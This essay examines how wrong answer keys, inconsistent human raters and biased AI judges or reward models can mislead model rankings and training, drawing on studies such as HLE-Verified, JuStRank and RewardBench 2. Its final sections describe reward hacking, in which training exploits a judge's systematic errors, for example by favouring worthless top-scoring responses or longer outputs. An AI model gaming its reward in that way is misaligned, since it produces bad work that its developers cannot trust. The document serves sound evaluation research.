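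The question writers had real credentials, but two features of the process made those credentials a poor guide to whether the answers were right. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos also blames the rule that a question could enter the test only if leading AI models got it wrong. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

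This kind of filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models can solve 90 percent of all the questions. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, the filter keeps the 95 that the models can't solve. If it also keeps all 50 with wrong keys, then 50 of the 145 remaining questions, or 34 percent, have wrong keys. The experts' 95 percent accuracy across all 1,000 questions doesn't apply to the ones the filter kept.

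Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, had already offered rewards for reports of major errors. After a further review, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, lower than FutureHouse's figure. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models tried to solve the question, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't count toward a model's score. The changes in models' scores imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a new problem statement or answer.

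One of the original answers shows how a specialist can go wrong. In the technique it covered, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept if the two were identical. The author answered slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is always, because the question was about the algorithm. An engineer might defend the original answer, which is a reason to record a question's assumptions as well as its author.

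The revisions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33 to 43 percent on the full test, and from 14 to 52 percent on questions with a revised problem or answer. Zhai and colleagues see such gains as evidence that the revisions are correct. But AI models had helped find the faulty questions and suggest repairs, so some of the gain could come from moving the answer key toward answers that models tend to give.

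The seven models with listed scores stayed in the same order, apart from a broken tie. An answer key with many errors can therefore rank models correctly, because the errors lower every model's score. The key would do more harm as a source of rewards, because each error would penalize a model for answering correctly.

### The same person three days later

People are the best experts on which of two responses they prefer, but they don't always give the same answer twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

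| First judgment | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed only to "about the same", which was also an option. With so few people, the 68 percent could easily be off by ten points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

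Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair and expresses it with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, the two judgments match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A single judgment would differ from the person's settled preference one time in five. For the strong preferences, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.85.

A reward model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would therefore match only about 85 percent of the strong judgments. The study's own model matched 72.8 percent, about 12 points below the best achievable score. The researchers tested it only on strong preferences because the slight ones were inconsistent. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the close comparisons, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

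## AI judges trusted for their average accuracy

An AI judge is also a source, and its verdicts are the individual examples. Developers usually choose a judge for its average accuracy. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each and counts how often the judge scores the better response higher. A developer may then use a judge that got 90 percent right to set the rewards for millions of individual responses, without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

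Researchers test judges in two ways, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Instance-level agreement is how often a judge is right about individual responses or pairs. System-level agreement is how well a judge ranks models by its average verdict on each.

### Right about models, wrong about responses

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, and A's response is better on 600 of them. A judge compares each pair and errs 35 percent of the time, whichever model wrote the better response. It will prefer A's response on about 390 of the 600 prompts where A is better and on about 140 of the other 400, or 530 in total. A judge like this will rank A above B about 97 percent of the time. But about 350 of its verdicts are wrong, and a developer who used its verdicts as preference labels would train on those errors.

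This is the best argument for trusting an average. The judge's errors shrink model A's lead from 200 prompts to 60 but don't reverse it, and more prompts make a wrong ranking even less likely. The judge's average behavior is enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better, because they never rely on a single verdict.

The argument requires errors to be equally common for both models. A second judge might also get 350 pairs wrong but favor B's style:

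| Judge's errors | Prefers A where A is better (600) | Prefers A where B is better (400) | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common for both | 390 | 140 | 530 |
| Mostly in B's favor | 300 | 50 | 350 |

Both judges are 65 percent accurate, but the second wrongly ranks B first, and more prompts would make that error more consistent. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) states that, in general, a judge's verdicts preserve the direction of the difference between two systems if the judge is better than chance and equally accurate on both. Unequal accuracy adds a distortion that more tasks don't remove.

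A judge that treats every model alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that equal treatment is enough for a correct ranking when the judge has two possible scores, but not when it has three or more. Suppose a judge scores responses as bad (1), fair (2) or good (3), but mistakes every fair response for a good one. If 60 percent of model A's responses are good and the rest are bad, while all of model B's are fair, A has the higher true average, 2.2 against 2.0. The judge would rank B higher, because it would give A an average of 2.2 and B an average of 3.

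### Translation metrics

Researchers in machine translation had this problem long before AI judges existed. BLEU, a standard metric, scores a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation of the same text. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments, which are usually sentences. A good translation gets a low score if it uses different words from the human one, but these errors mostly average out over a large test set.

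Careless human ratings might explain some of the gap, but *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found much lower correlations for segments than for systems even when experts did the rating.

The high figure for systems also depends on which systems one compares. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) warns that metrics reliably separate poor translation systems from good ones but do not reliably separate similar systems, which researchers usually need to do. Wei and Jia's *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) found that metrics can beat human ratings when two systems are close or when there are few ratings. It describes human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, and metrics as biased but consistent. The two findings are compatible because a metric can be unreliable on similar systems and still be more reliable than a small number of human ratings.

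The difference between system-level and segment-level performance persists with language models. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at evaluating whole translation systems, but metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on individual segments.

### AI judges as rankers

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI judges rank models. Eight reward models and ten language models scored 63 models' responses to the same 500 prompts. Each language model judged in four ways, such as giving a score from 0 to 100 or comparing the response with one from a fixed model. Each way counted as a separate judge, which made 48 judges and 1.5 million scores in total. The paper then compared each judge's ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between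 two anonymous models' responses.

The best judge's ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the voters' ranking, so the two rankings put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, slightly ahead of a Llama model with 405 billion. The judges with the best RewardBench scores weren't always the best at ranking models. However, Gera and colleagues used somewhat different prompts from RewardBench's, and developers may have tuned some reward models to do well on that benchmark.

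Bias for or against particular models and decisiveness help explain why some judges ranked models better than others. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first, while the judges' median rank for an older GPT-4 was 38, though voters ranked it 27th. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model ranked worse (r = −0.56). Decisive judges generally ranked better (r = 0.55), even though decisiveness exaggerates the difference between models. For example, when voters preferred the stronger of two models about 80 percent of the time, the largest Llama judge tended to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time.

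In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) repeated the comparison with newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes involving nine models. The judges saw the same responses as the voters, unlike in JuStRank. The table shows each judge's agreement with individual votes, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and how many of the 36 pairs of models it ranked in the same order as the voters.

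| Judge | Agreement with single votes | Model pairs in voters' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

The first two judges ranked the models well despite agreeing poorly with single votes. Their kappas partly understate how well they judged, because Han and Kim left out tied votes and so counted every tie a judge declared as a disagreement. Each vote also came from one person, who might have chosen differently on another day. For 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear winner among voters, 25 verdicts from either judge reliably identified that winner, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes.

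Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, GPT-6 Luna, the worst judge, failed to reliably identify the voters' winner on 16 of the 23 pairs. It favored Anthropic's models by about 25 percentage points more than voters did. Han and Kim had turned its reasoning off, which may have contributed. They point out that voters' preferences aren't the same as correctness, so the larger Claude models aren't necessarily worse judges than Haiku.

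A second judge is an unreliable check. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges ranked 14 models almost identically (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98) but agreed only moderately on single items (kappas of 0.53 to 0.64). Their errors could average out, or the judges could share a bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found such a bias in AI judges of search results. The judges placed every search system based on a language model above certain rankings built from human judgments, while people placed those systems below them.

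In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten judges. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored this correlation.

### Weak subjects behind a good average

A judge's average accuracy can also hide a subject on which the judge is usually wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asked judges to pick the one correct response out of four in most subjects, so guessing scores 25 percent. Some of the results follow, in percent, with an average that also includes a sixth test, on questions with several right answers.

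| Subject | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

The precise instructions were constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". QRM-Gemma-2-27B chose the wrong response on almost two thirds of these prompts, although its average score was 76.7. That average gives each subject equal weight, but a developer's prompts may not be evenly split among the subjects. If 80 percent of them tested precise instructions and 20 percent tested safety, this judge's expected accuracy would be about 49 percent.

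Newer judges also differ more than a single benchmark may show. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), four judges scored between 84.5 and 85.1 percent on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Two of them were much further apart on JudgeBench, which has harder response pairs with subtle errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 79.1 percent, so DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong almost six times as often.

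### From benchmark score to trained model

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any further training. In reinforcement learning, with PPO or a similar method, the model learns to write responses that score higher.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling or PPO. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each one in turn as the truth and measured how well the other nine substituted for it. The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Measuring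 accuracy by subject helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

Malik and colleagues found a similar split with real benchmarks. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. When they used 17 reward models for PPO, very low scores predicted poor results, but most reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 worked about equally well. Some high-scoring ones did badly because they were built from a different model than the one being trained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

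One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for the model's responses, and the increase is larger the further above average it scores. Suppose a model's typical responses to a prompt are either good or bad. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly but hardly changes the model, while one that scores them 0.9 and 0.2 changes it quickly.

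Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model learns slowly whenever its likely responses receive reward-model scores with low variance, however accurately the reward model ranks them. To test this, they built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave most responses similar scores. It improved a small language model more slowly than reward models that were only 59 to 66 percent accurate on that model's responses. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy.

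The comparison included a reward model built to be both accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Razin and colleagues also found that training for longer with an inaccurate reward model could eventually lower true quality. Like Wen and colleagues, they used another reward model as the ground truth, so neither study measured people's preferences directly.

### Why optimization finds the errors

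A benchmark measures a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training changes which responses the judge scores. Training favors responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the judge overrated it.

If the judge's errors are random, they mostly just make selection less efficient. Suppose quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The judge ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly. When it picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the winner's score averages 2.5 points above the mean, but its true quality averages only 1.25 points above. Error accounts for the other 1.25 points, as the shrinkage formula predicts. A perfect judge would gain 1.77 points, but 1.25 is still a substantial improvement.

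A rare systematic error can do much more damage. A judge might rank all responses perfectly except for one worthless kind, which it gives the highest possible score. If 1 percent of the model's responses are of this kind, the judge still ranks about 98 percent of random pairs correctly. But when it chooses the best of 16 responses, it will pick a worthless one 15 percent of the time, and with 100 responses this rises to 63 percent. Reinforcement learning can make worthless responses even more common, because each reward makes the model more likely to write that kind again. The judge with 98 percent accuracy could therefore ruin a model that the judge with 75 percent accuracy would have improved.

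Something like this seems to have happened in *R-Align* (2026), which used two judges with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily with both, but the model's average performance kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

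Optimization can also distort comparisons between systems. Some translation systems write many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that a ranking based on such metrics may favor these systems, so the official ranking relies on human judgments. Averages are therefore not enough to compare models if developers have optimized one of them against the judge, because the judge's errors then mostly favor that model.

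Some errors don't matter for training, such as when a judge misranks two responses that the model would almost never write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that account for how much each error would harm training. These measures usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A developer can also look for harmful errors directly by having people check the highest-scoring responses at intervals during training. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 responses would contain about one worthless response, while a sample of 100 responses that were each the highest-scoring of 100 would contain about 63.
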